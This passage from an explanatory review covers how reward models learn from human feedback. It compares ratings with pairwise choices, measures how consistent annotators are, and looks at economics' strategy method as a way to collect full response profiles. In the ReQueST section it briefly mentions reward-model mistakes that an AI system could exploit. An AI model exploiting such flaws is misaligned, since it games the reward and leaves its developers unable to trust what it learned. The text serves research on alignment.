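For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. An earlier method divided the range of rewards into fixed bands, one per rating, and pulled each clip's reward towards the middle of its band. R4 needs no bands, and clips with the same rating can have quite different rewards.

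Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate 100 clips in one or both of two robot tasks and let them choose how many classes to use, which ranged from 4 to 12. Some people put just one clip in a class, and people often gave different ratings to clips that had similar scores under the task's own scoring. Even so, robots learned faster and performed better with rewards from R4 than from the earlier method. However, the researchers trained a separate reward model for each person, so they never had to combine ratings from strict and lenient raters.

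R4, which learns from ratings, was compared with choice-based methods only in simulation. With the same number of questions for each method, R4 led to better final performance than every other method tested, including three that learn from choices, in four of six tasks. The ratings also required half as much viewing, because a rating involves watching one clip and a choice involves watching two. But the simulated annotators rated clips by their true score, without the inconsistency that makes real ratings difficult.

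### When ratings and choices disagree

If ratings and choices measured the same preference, a reply with a higher rating would usually win a direct comparison. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of replies. Thirteen crowd workers rated the replies one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose the better reply in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's answers to each question and compared the ratings with the choices. They did the same with GPT-3.5 on 42,000 pairs.

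| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both forms favour the same reply | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both forms give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One form gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The two forms favour opposite replies | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and choices disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. In most of these disagreements, one form gave a tie and the other a winner, which is less serious than the two giving opposite winners. When both gave a winner, people's ratings and choices favoured the same reply about two-thirds of the time. Overall, people's ratings and choices matched for only 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of answers with the same shares of ties and winners.

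It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from the form of the question, because different people gave the ratings and the choices, and people disagree even when they answer the same question. Agreement between one worker's choices and the combined choices of three others was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". The study also doesn't report how often people would contradict their own choices if asked again. The GPT-3.5 results avoid the problem of different raters because one model gave both kinds of answer, but they don't show that people would behave the same way.

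In a further test, the researchers showed two replies side by side and asked for a rating of each. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs. Both sets used the same scale, so seeing the replies together may have changed the judgements, though ordinary noise could also explain much of the disagreement.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that ratings and choices draw attention to different qualities. They report in their abstract that people rated dense replies higher but preferred accuracy when choosing, though their most detailed example shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, and both replies broke some of them. Two of the three people who chose preferred the denser reply, one of them because the other reply was "kind of boring". The people who rated the replies checked them against the rules, and gave the denser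 one a 2 and the other a 4. The people who chose seem instead to have compared the replies with each other. A few examples cannot show which qualities people generally favour when rating or choosing.

Psychologists have found a more systematic conflict. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two gambles and, separately, to put a price on each. One gamble had a high chance of a modest win and the other a low chance of a large win, with similar average payouts. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that people focus more on the dollar amounts they could win when they have to name a price in dollars.

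Random slips would produce reversals in both directions, but most of these went the same way. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later repeated the experiment with real payments, expecting the effect to disappear, but it didn't. Pricing, like rating, means assigning a number to one option at a time, so ratings of chatbot replies could plausibly have a similar bias. To show this, researchers would need to find a quality that people consistently favour more when rating than when choosing, and Bansal and colleagues' evidence on that is mixed.

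### The form of the test can change the winner

Disagreement between forms of feedback also affects how developers compare finished systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new prompts, a language model generated 64 replies, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then compared the selected replies with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

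When people judged replies by choosing between them, those picked by the reward model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time, those picked by the model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and randomly drawn replies won 33.9%. When people judged by rating, the ratings-trained model led by only 0.7 percentage points. With 553 prompts, each win rate could be off by about 4 points, so that lead means little. It is clearer that the choice-trained model's lead of almost 6 points disappeared when people rated replies instead of choosing between them.

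With GPT-3.5 as the judge and reward models built on a smaller language model, the winner depended on whether GPT-3.5 chose between responses or rated them. The model trained on choices led the one trained on ratings by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 chose, but trailed it by 42.0% to 47.7% when GPT-3.5 rated. The result was similar when the researchers converted the ratings into choices before training, so the loss function cannot be the only cause. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each reward model may simply have learned how GPT-3.5 answers one form of question.

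### Training on both

Public datasets rarely contain ratings and choices for the same replies, so the two are hard to compare as training data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two replies on several five-point scales, including one for helpfulness, and then say which reply was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both replies as invalid. At least three people judged most pairs.

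Choices and ratings agreed far more closely than in the crowd-worker study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is partly because the same people gave both answers, one directly after the other, and may have wanted to be consistent. Choices still added detail, since the annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

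Cleaning the data also raises the measured agreement between annotators. The raw choices scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread answers or no clear preference, which raised the score to 0.88. Removing disagreement is bound to raise the score, so 0.88 is a better description of the cleaned dataset than of the annotators.

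The researchers tried several ways of training on the choices. The most successful, which they call Scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplies the logistic loss by the strength of the preference m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big)$$

A reply that is much better counts as if three annotators had chosen it. Another version subtracts m from the reward difference inside the logistic function, which trains the model to widen the gap between the two replies' rewards. This version did no better overall than ignoring preference strength.

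| Training | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The extrapolation in the last row moves the model further in the direction that training on choices moved it. RewardBench, the test of reward models, has 2,985 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about half a point. The difference between ratings and weighted choices is therefore negligible, and the gain from combining them is small enough that chance could explain it. RewardBench also scores models on picking the better of two replies, so it is a test of choices, and a test based on ratings might rank the models differently.

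However, the resulting scores have different meanings. A model trained on the helpfulness ratings usually gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use it to discard replies below a certain standard. The scores of the best combined model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench and make sense only when compared with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues consider models trained on ratings best for filtering data, and Bradley–Terry models best for RLHF, where the accuracy of the comparison matters more.

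## Would the same person give the same answer again?

Ratings and choices often disagree, but people also contradict themselves when the form of the question stays the same. Suppose someone choosing between two options gives their usual answer 90% of the time. If they answer the same question twice, their answers will match only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. So if two forms of a question produce different answers in 18% of cases, the form may have had no effect. To tell, researchers need to know how often people give the same answer when a question is repeated in the same form.

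They seldom do, because most preference datasets contain no repeated questions. Developers more often report inter-annotator agreement, which measures something else.

### Agreeing with others and agreeing with oneself

In the table's hypothetical example, many annotators compare a short reply with a detailed one. The table shows how often their answers match and the largest share of answers a reward model could predict correctly.

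| Annotators | Same person, asked twice | Two different people | Best accuracy, one model for everyone | Best accuracy, one model per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always pick the short reply, half always the detailed one | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone picks the short reply 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Annotators agree with each other half the time in both the top and bottom rows. In the top row they have firm but opposite preferences, so a developer could train a reward model for each group. In the bottom row they have no stable preferences for a model to learn. The developer can tell these cases apart only by asking the same annotators the same questions again.

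*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites earlier papers that report agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI and 63% for Anthropic. These figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other, while Anthropic selected them for writing skill.

The rate at which people agree limits how accurate a shared reward model can be, but the limit can be higher than that rate. If a share p of people pick the more popular reply, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always predicts the more popular reply is right with probability p. If opinion is split in the same proportion on every pair, 63% agreement therefore allows up to 76% accuracy. But if everyone agrees on 26% of pairs and picks at random on the rest, agreement is also 63% and accuracy cannot exceed 63%. With 76% agreement,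 the maximum accuracy is between 76% and 86%. These limits apply to predicting individual answers, and predicting a majority vote is easier.

### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people repeat their answers to moral questions. Participants read about two fictional patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the descriptions listed five facts, such as how many years of life the transplant would add and how long the patient had waited.

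Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled to make the repeats harder to notice. The researchers analysed data from the 52 of 82 participants who answered at least 300 questions.

People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs designed to divide opinion. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and simpler descriptions, the figures for divisive pairs were 90% to 95%. The paper's abstract says people changed their answers to controversial questions 10–18% of the time, but its detailed results show about 10–14%.

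These figures make people look more consistent than a simple retest would. A person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often, so even someone who answers at random scores at least 50%. For a pair with a score of 86%, the spread between participants implies that two answers from the same person matched about 80% of the time.

On that pair, 53% of all answers favoured patient A, so answers from two different people would match only about half the time. A single model for everyone could predict at most 53% of the answers, while a separate model for each person could predict up to 86%. Most of the disagreement came from differences between people rather than from people changing their minds.

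Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the same pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, while answers that matched it took 9.1 seconds. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They were less consistent when the choice was close, according to a Bradley–Terry model of how much weight each person gave to each fact.

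A larger study found similar rates of change but also signs that some people's preferences shift. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions about kidney patients. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on difficult pairs.

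The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 people with the least stable answers and models, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as those people answered more questions. Others came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot show which.

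All these choices were hypothetical, and most participants had probably thought little about the subject. The rates may be different for comparisons of chatbot replies.

### Answers without a preference behind them

An unstable answer may also come from someone who has no preference. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked about the same political issue months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

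In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide annotators' answers into four types and propose ways to detect them.

| Type of answer | What happens | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Repeat the question later and look for large changes |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the question without changing its meaning |
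| Measurement artefact | The answer reflects confusion, inattention or the layout of the task | Change the order of the options and look for illogical answers |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Check that answers survive time and rewording, fit related views and predict behaviour |

These tests miss annotators who consistently answer a different question from the one intended. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own answers on a retest, so researchers would have to interview them or compare how different groups use the word to discover the difference.

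The researchers looked for inconsistencies in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave for nearly identical prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. However, the replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and people can reasonably rate different replies differently.

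They then examined the 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and chatbot, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave a chatbot's ordinary response to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

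The examples show that large reversals happen, but the classification relies on the researchers' view of which subjects people could have preferences about. They classed every inconsistency about greetings and thanks as a non-attitude because they could think of no plausible preference behind it. The 44 pairs also don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency.

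The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful the same 150 chatbot requests are, from 0 to 100. No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar ones. They considered three pairs of requests to have the same meaning, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

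But one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and annotators may not have agreed. The average ratings of the two reactor requests differed by 15 points, which suggests that many people saw a real difference. Two requests about finding security flaws in an app are better evidence because their average ratings were almost equal. Even so, 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

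### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and moves the average rating by about 13 points.

1. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
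2. For each annotator, they calculated the variance of the ratings within every theme that had at least five requests.
3. They divided this by the average variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings.
4. They averaged the results for each annotator and split the annotators at the median.

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

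This ratio measures how much people's ratings vary across different requests on one theme, not whether they would repeat their answers. Those requests can differ greatly in how harmful they are, because Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, with an emphasis on borderline ones.

Suppose two annotators rate five increasingly harmful requests on one theme. A strict one gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and a more permissive one gives 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100. If random sets of five ratings have an average variance of 1,000 for both people, the strict annotator's ratio is 0.06 and the permissive one's is 1.36. The filter would keep the strict annotator and might remove the permissive one, even if both would give the same ratings again.

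The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as more harmful, by 13.19 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements, but the example shows that the ratio itself could produce some of this difference. Because 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

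The 18.6% figure is also unclear. The researchers simulated majority votes by repeatedly drawing five annotators and counting a request as harmful if most rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the changes from both halves. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably also change some verdicts, because so many of the requests are borderline.

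The filter could therefore remove people because of their views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict the inconsistency ratio, so the filter probably doesn't single out one social group. But people in the same group can disagree about harm, and the filter mostly removes the permissive ones. Li and colleagues found that some of the disagreement in PluriHarms is systematic. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, so most of it has other causes, including the requests themselves.

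Repeating some requests would show which permissive annotators are unreliable and which disagree with the other annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering by their measure would produce a better reward model.

### Close calls and hidden differences

People may also answer inconsistently because they fail to notice an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model. If Δ is the difference in reward that an annotator would see after careful thought, the probability of choosing A over B is

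$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\eta + \beta \Delta)$$

Here β measures how much of the difference the annotator notices, and it can vary between comparisons. The term η covers habits unrelated to quality, such as picking the reply on the left or the one in a familiar format.

Suppose η is zero and people choose A 55% of the time. The replies may be close in quality, with Δ = 0.2 and β = 1, or A may be much better in a way few people notice, with Δ = 2 and β = 0.1. Both cases produce the same choice rate because it depends only on the product βΔ. A developer who assumes β is constant will conclude that A is only slightly better, even if B contains a serious but well-hidden mistake.

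Differences in attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose that A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same structure, so people easily notice that B is better (β = 1). A looks very different, which makes it hard to compare with either (β = 0.1). With 100 choices on each pair, the expected results are:

| Pair | Wins for the better reply | Wins for the other |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 52 | 48 |
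| A and C | 55 | 45 |
| B and C | 73 | 27 |

The majority is right about every pair. But when every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by their total wins, and B has 121 while A has 107, so the reward model learns that B is best. More choices of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error comes from assuming that people notice every difference equally well.

Xing also finds that votes on Chatbot Arena contain more circular patterns than chance would produce, so no single set of scores fits them. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could voters who want different things or who judge the same chatbots on different prompts.

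Hidden differences probably mattered less in the kidney studies, where participants saw all the facts in a short table. Chatbot replies can be long, and a factual error may be hard to spot without checking.

### Is choosing A three times in four just a weak preference?

Someone who chooses A 75% of the time will contradict themselves on 37.5% of retests. This isn't necessarily a problem for a reward model. With β set to 1, the Bradley–Terry model fits these choices with a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and correctly predicts that the person will choose B a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be reasonable.

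Even non-attitudes may do limited harm. Suppose that 70% of annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other 30% choose at random. Overall, annotators choose A 78% of the time, so the estimated gap falls from 2.2 to 1.3 but still favours A. If the share of random answers is similar for every pair, all the gaps shrink but the order of the replies stays the same, and the developer mainly needs more data. If annotators answer at random much more often on some subjects than on others, the estimated gaps are no longer comparable.

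The finding by Boerstler and colleagues that people change their answers mostly on close calls also supports this interpretation. It is correct for an individual if three conditions hold:

- **The probability stays the same over time.** Someone who always chose A last week and now chooses at random has an average of 75%, but that average describes neither week. The changes that Keswani and colleagues found suggest that this condition fails for some people.
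- **The variation does not depend on irrelevant details.** If a person changes their answer whenever the wording changes, the reward model may learn to reward the wording.
- **The person has noticed the important differences.** Otherwise the preference may look weak only because the better reply's advantage is hard to see.

With one answer per person, researchers also cannot tell weak preferences from disagreement between people. If 75% of answers favour A, each person may choose A 75% of the time, or three quarters of people may always choose A while the rest always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model treats these cases alike, although in the second a quarter of people would get a system they consistently dislike.

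Repeating a few questions in the same form could separate annotators' inconsistency from the effect of changing the question's form. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a later session. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even 20 give only a rough measure of one person's reliability. If the true match rate is 80%, the estimate could be off by about 18 percentage points either way. Pooling repeats from many annotators would give a much more precise average to compare with the disagreement between two forms of question.

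## What is a full response profile, and when should it match a single choice?

A full response profile records what a person would do in every situation that might arise, including those that never do, whereas asking the same question twice only produces more answers about one situation. Standard game theory predicts that people will give the same answers in a profile as in single choices. The prediction holds if people care only about what happens, but it can fail if they also care about what they said they would do.

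### From Selten's plans to a list of offers

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967, in an experiment about competition between a few large firms. Brandts and Charness recount in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (2011) that participants first played the game by making single choices. Once they understood it, they wrote a complete plan, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on. Selten wanted thoughtful answers and a way to see how people reasoned.

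Most economists now use a shorter version with simpler games and no practice rounds or advice. In an ultimatum game with 11 possible offers, a full profile gives the experimenter 11 answers instead of the one that a single choice gives. The experimenter can also ask for the lowest offer the responder would accept, a threshold that implies all 11 answers.

The threshold version is quick, but it allows only 12 replies (one of the 11 offers, or none), compared with 2,048 possible profiles. It assumes that anyone who accepts an offer would also accept every higher one. A responder who would accept 5 dollars but refuse 9, perhaps because the larger offer embarrasses her, cannot say so.

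Asking people for a threshold can also change their answers. Brandts and Charness describe an experiment by Sally Blount and Max Bazerman with a 10-dollar ultimatum game. The median minimum was 5.00 dollars when responders had to name the smallest amount they would accept, but 2.50 dollars when they went through a series of specific offers instead. Naming a minimum is a kind of pricing, and people's prices also conflicted with their choices in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with gambles.

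*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses a related procedure, the multiple price list, for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The user chooses repeatedly between a safer and a riskier option, and the risk changes step by step until the user finds a level acceptable. The point at which the user switches serves as a threshold. Long lists are demanding, so users may make mistakes or give up.

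Economists have also used different methods to make the answers affect the outcome. Olivier Armantier let responders change their minimum after seeing the offer, but the computer accepted a change only half the time, so the original number could still apply. Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter used a game in which four people pay into a common fund. Everyone chose a contribution and filled in a table with a contribution for each of 21 possible averages of the others' payments. A random draw then decided whose table would be used.

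### What a profile adds

Profiles are most obviously useful for situations that rarely arise. In a game designed by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, the first player can end the game with 550 units for each player or leave the decision to the second. The second player then chooses either 400 units for each player or 375 for herself and 750 for the first player. Of 66 first players, only five left the decision to the second. Single choices would have produced five answers, but the strategy method produced 66. With five answers, an estimate of the share of people who would make the generous choice could be off by about 44 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for 66 answers.

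A profile also shows how each person's answers relate to one another. Suppose each responder sees only one offer, and 60% of those offered 3 dollars accept, while 40% of those offered 2 dollars do. The share of people who would accept 3 dollars but refuse 2 could then be anything from 20% to 60%. It is 20% if everyone who would accept 2 dollars would also accept 3. It is 60% if everyone who would accept 2 dollars would refuse 3, which would be strange but is consistent with these data. In a profile, the same person answers both questions, so the experimenter can count how many people accept 3 dollars but refuse 2.

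Comparing answers from the same people is also more precise than comparing answers from different groups. If 100 people answer a question about 3 dollars and another 100 answer one about 2 dollars, a 20-point difference in acceptance between the groups has a standard error of about 7 points. If the same 100 people answer both questions and everyone who accepts 2 dollars also accepts 3, the standard error is 4 points. The profile needs half as many people and gives a more precise estimate because differences between strict and lenient people cancel out.

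### Why game theory predicts the same answers

Suppose a responder believes that offer k will arrive with probability p_k. Her profile s contains an answer s_k for each offer, and u_k(s_k) is how much she values the resulting outcome. The expected value of the whole profile is

$$U(s) = \sum_k p_k\, u_k(s_k)$$

Each answer appears in only one term. Her answer to the 3-dollar offer matters only if that offer arrives, so she can choose the best answer to each offer separately. An offer's probability scales its term but doesn't change which answer is better. The best profile therefore consists of the answers she would give if she faced each offer on its own.

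If she thinks an offer will never arrive (p_k = 0), both answers are equally good, so theorists have to add the assumption that she still picks the one that would be better if the offer came.

The value u_k can include a dislike of risk or inequality, or concern for the other player, so she doesn't have to be selfish. Chen and Schonger show in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I* that the prediction holds for any preference that depends only on how much money each player receives. The prediction can hold even when emotions matter. In one of their examples, a player wants to be kind to people who support her cause and unkind to everyone else, and she behaves the same way under both procedures.

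Their objection is that experimenters control the money in a game but not what the players value. The two procedures pay the same amounts for the same answers, so they are equivalent in money. For them to be equivalent in what players value, the value v of having stated profile s when offer k arrives must satisfy

$$v(s, k) = a + b\, u_k(s_k), \qquad b > 0$$

where a and b are constants for each player. The right-hand side contains only the answer to the offer that arrived. If a responder feels ashamed of having agreed to accept an insulting offer, even though she in fact received a fair one, an answer about one situation affects how she feels in another and the condition fails. Chen and Schonger mention duty, self-image and concern about other people's intentions as motives that could have this effect.

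Another reason some game theorists doubt the prediction is that the strategy method changes the order in which the players move, because the responder commits herself before she sees the offer. Selten himself, with John Harsanyi, argued that a game's solution has to depend on that order.

### Illustration: a refusal worth 3 cents

This invented example follows the logic of one by Chen and Schonger. A responder gets as much satisfaction from saying she refuses a 10-cent offer as from receiving 3 cents. If she faces the offer, she accepts it, because 10 cents is worth more to her than the satisfaction of refusing.

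Now suppose she has to answer in advance and thinks there is a 20% chance that the offer will arrive. Refusing costs her 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents in expectation, but she gets the full 3 cents' worth of satisfaction from saying no, so she refuses. She understands the choice and answers honestly, and real money depends on her answer both times.

| Chance that the offer arrives | Expected cost of refusing | Value of stating a refusal | Her answer |
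|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (single choice) | 10 cents | 3 cents | Accept |
| 50% | 5 cents | 3 cents | Accept |
| 20% | 2 cents | 3 cents | Refuse |
| 2% | 0.2 cents | 3 cents | Refuse |

She refuses whenever the chance is below 30%. This is awkward for the strategy method, because its main advantage is collecting answers about rare situations, where people have the least to lose from a stated answer.

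The result depends on when she feels the satisfaction. If she feels it only when the offer arrives and she turns it down, the satisfaction is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 cents in expectation. That is less than 2 cents, so she accepts under both procedures. The result also depends on which choice she feels good about. A responder who took pride in having agreed to accept a mean offer would also accept under both, since accepting already earns her more money.

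The example shows that the two procedures can differ, but not how often they do or in which direction. Anger at a real insult could make people refuse more often when they face the offer, and Brandts and Charness found that people tend to punish others less under the strategy method. Filling in a whole profile may also change how people think. The economist Alvin Roth pointed out that people then have to consider every situation, when they could otherwise concentrate on the ones that arise.

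### A profile for a chatbot's replies

An annotator could give a response profile for a chatbot in much the same way. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Reply A gives exact doses, and reply B gives a short warning and advises the user to ask an adult or a doctor. The annotator says which reply is right for a child, for a nurse and when the chatbot doesn't know who is asking. With two replies and three cases, there are eight possible profiles.

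Let r(y, k) be the reward of reply y for user k, and let w_k and l_k be the replies that the annotator chose and rejected for that user. With the Bradley–Terry model for each answer, the probability of the profile is

$$P(\text{profile}) = \prod_{k} \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(w_k, k) - r(l_k, k)]\big)$$

The corresponding loss is the sum of three logistic losses. A developer could therefore train on profiles with the usual method, by adding a description of the user to the prompt and treating each answer as a separate comparison.

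For example, suppose A is better by 2 for a nurse and B is better by 6 for a child. If the annotator assumes that 20% of unknown users are children and the rest are like the nurse, A is better for an unknown user by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4. With β = 1, the annotator chooses A for the nurse, B for the child and A for the unknown user with probability 0.88 × 0.998 × 0.60 ≈ 0.53. If the annotator assumes that more than 25% are children, B is better for an unknown user. Two annotators can therefore agree about every known user and disagree about the unknown one only because they have different beliefs about who uses the chatbot. Their full profiles would show that they agree about the known users, whereas single choices for an unknown user would look like a disagreement about the replies.

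Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once the rewards are fixed. This assumption fails if some annotators are generally more cautious than others. Suppose 100 annotators give three answers each, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. These 300 answers give only as precise an estimate of how much annotators like detailed replies overall as 150 answers from different people. Treating them as 300 independent answers would overstate the precision of the estimate.

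A profile can differ from single choices even when its answers are independent. In the 3-cent example, the responder's answer about the 10-cent offer doesn't depend on her other answers, yet it differs from what she would do if the offer arrived. The likelihood therefore also assumes that the difference in reward behind each answer is the same as in a single choice. Annotators normally have no stake in the outcome, so even a slight satisfaction from appearing strict about children could determine their answer when the options are close.

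Finally, the formula uses the same β for every user, although people may take less care over unlikely situations. If the choice formula applies to whole profiles and annotators value each profile by its expected reward, each factor becomes σ(β p_k [r(w_k, k) − r(l_k, k)]). With β = 1, a reply whose reward is higher by 2 then wins 88% of the time if the situation is certain, but only 51% of the time if it has a 2% chance of arising. Annotators who answer each question as if the situation had already arisen would not show this effect. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar noise term to represent how committed an annotator is to the task, so a developer could estimate β separately for common and rare situations.

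### Training on situations that have not arisen

No published study appears to have compared a reward model trained on people's response profiles with one trained on their single choices. The closest work shares only some features with the strategy method.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) comes close to the chatbot example, using datasets in which the preference between replies reverses when the context changes. Existing preference models sometimes failed to account for the added context, and training on the reversals greatly improved their context-specific predictions. But the datasets are synthetic, so the results don't show whether people would give the same answers in a profile as in a single choice.

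In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) train reward models on behaviour that has not occurred. They give the example of a runaway train that can stay on its track or switch to another. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who thinks it wrong to divert harm onto another person agree in most everyday situations. They disagree only in rare ones, such as when five people are on the current track and one is on the other, so a reward model has to learn about these rare situations.

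Their method, ReQueST, works as follows.

1. It learns a simulator from recorded behaviour.
2. It uses the simulator to create new behaviour for the user to judge.
3. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. It retrains the reward model on the labels and repeats the process.

ReQueST creates four kinds of behaviour: some that the reward model is unsure about, some that it scores very highly, some that it scores very low and some unlike anything in the training data. The high-scoring behaviour can reveal mistakes that an AI system would otherwise exploit. To keep the behaviour τ realistic, the method maximises

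$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J measures how well τ serves one of these four purposes, p(τ) is its probability under the simulator and λ sets the importance of realism.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so reward models trained on real behaviour never learned about the trap, and agents using them failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. However, the researchers had designed the task so that real behaviour would rarely reach the trap. When the agent started the test where it had started training, ReQueST did no better than training on real behaviour. ReQueST did help in a car-racing game where training and testing began the same way, because real driving produced few examples of unsafe behaviour.

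The users in these experiments were computer programs that labelled behaviour according to the true reward. They gave a situation the same label whether it was real or imagined, so the experiments cannot show whether people would do the same.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with people. Contractors watched simulated clips of an agent collecting apples near a cliff edge and drew a curve showing how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The reward model needed 700 of these curves, or about 10 hours of work, although recording the behaviour for the simulator took another 160 hours. The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three, but it fell at least 900 times while learning and had 3 to 20 times as many falls in total.

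This shows that people can judge imagined behaviour well enough to train a useful agent. But Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to base their curves on the distance to the nearest apple and to give negative values near the edge, so the curves reflect how well they followed a rule more than what they preferred. The study also had no comparison group that judged real clips.

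## Do full response profiles and single choices agree in experiments?

Most experiments that compare response profiles with single choices find no clear difference. The main exceptions are games in which people can punish or repay each other, where researchers disagree about the direction of the difference.

### A survey of 29 comparisons

Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of full response profiles and single choices from games about bargaining, trust, auctions and markets. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results.

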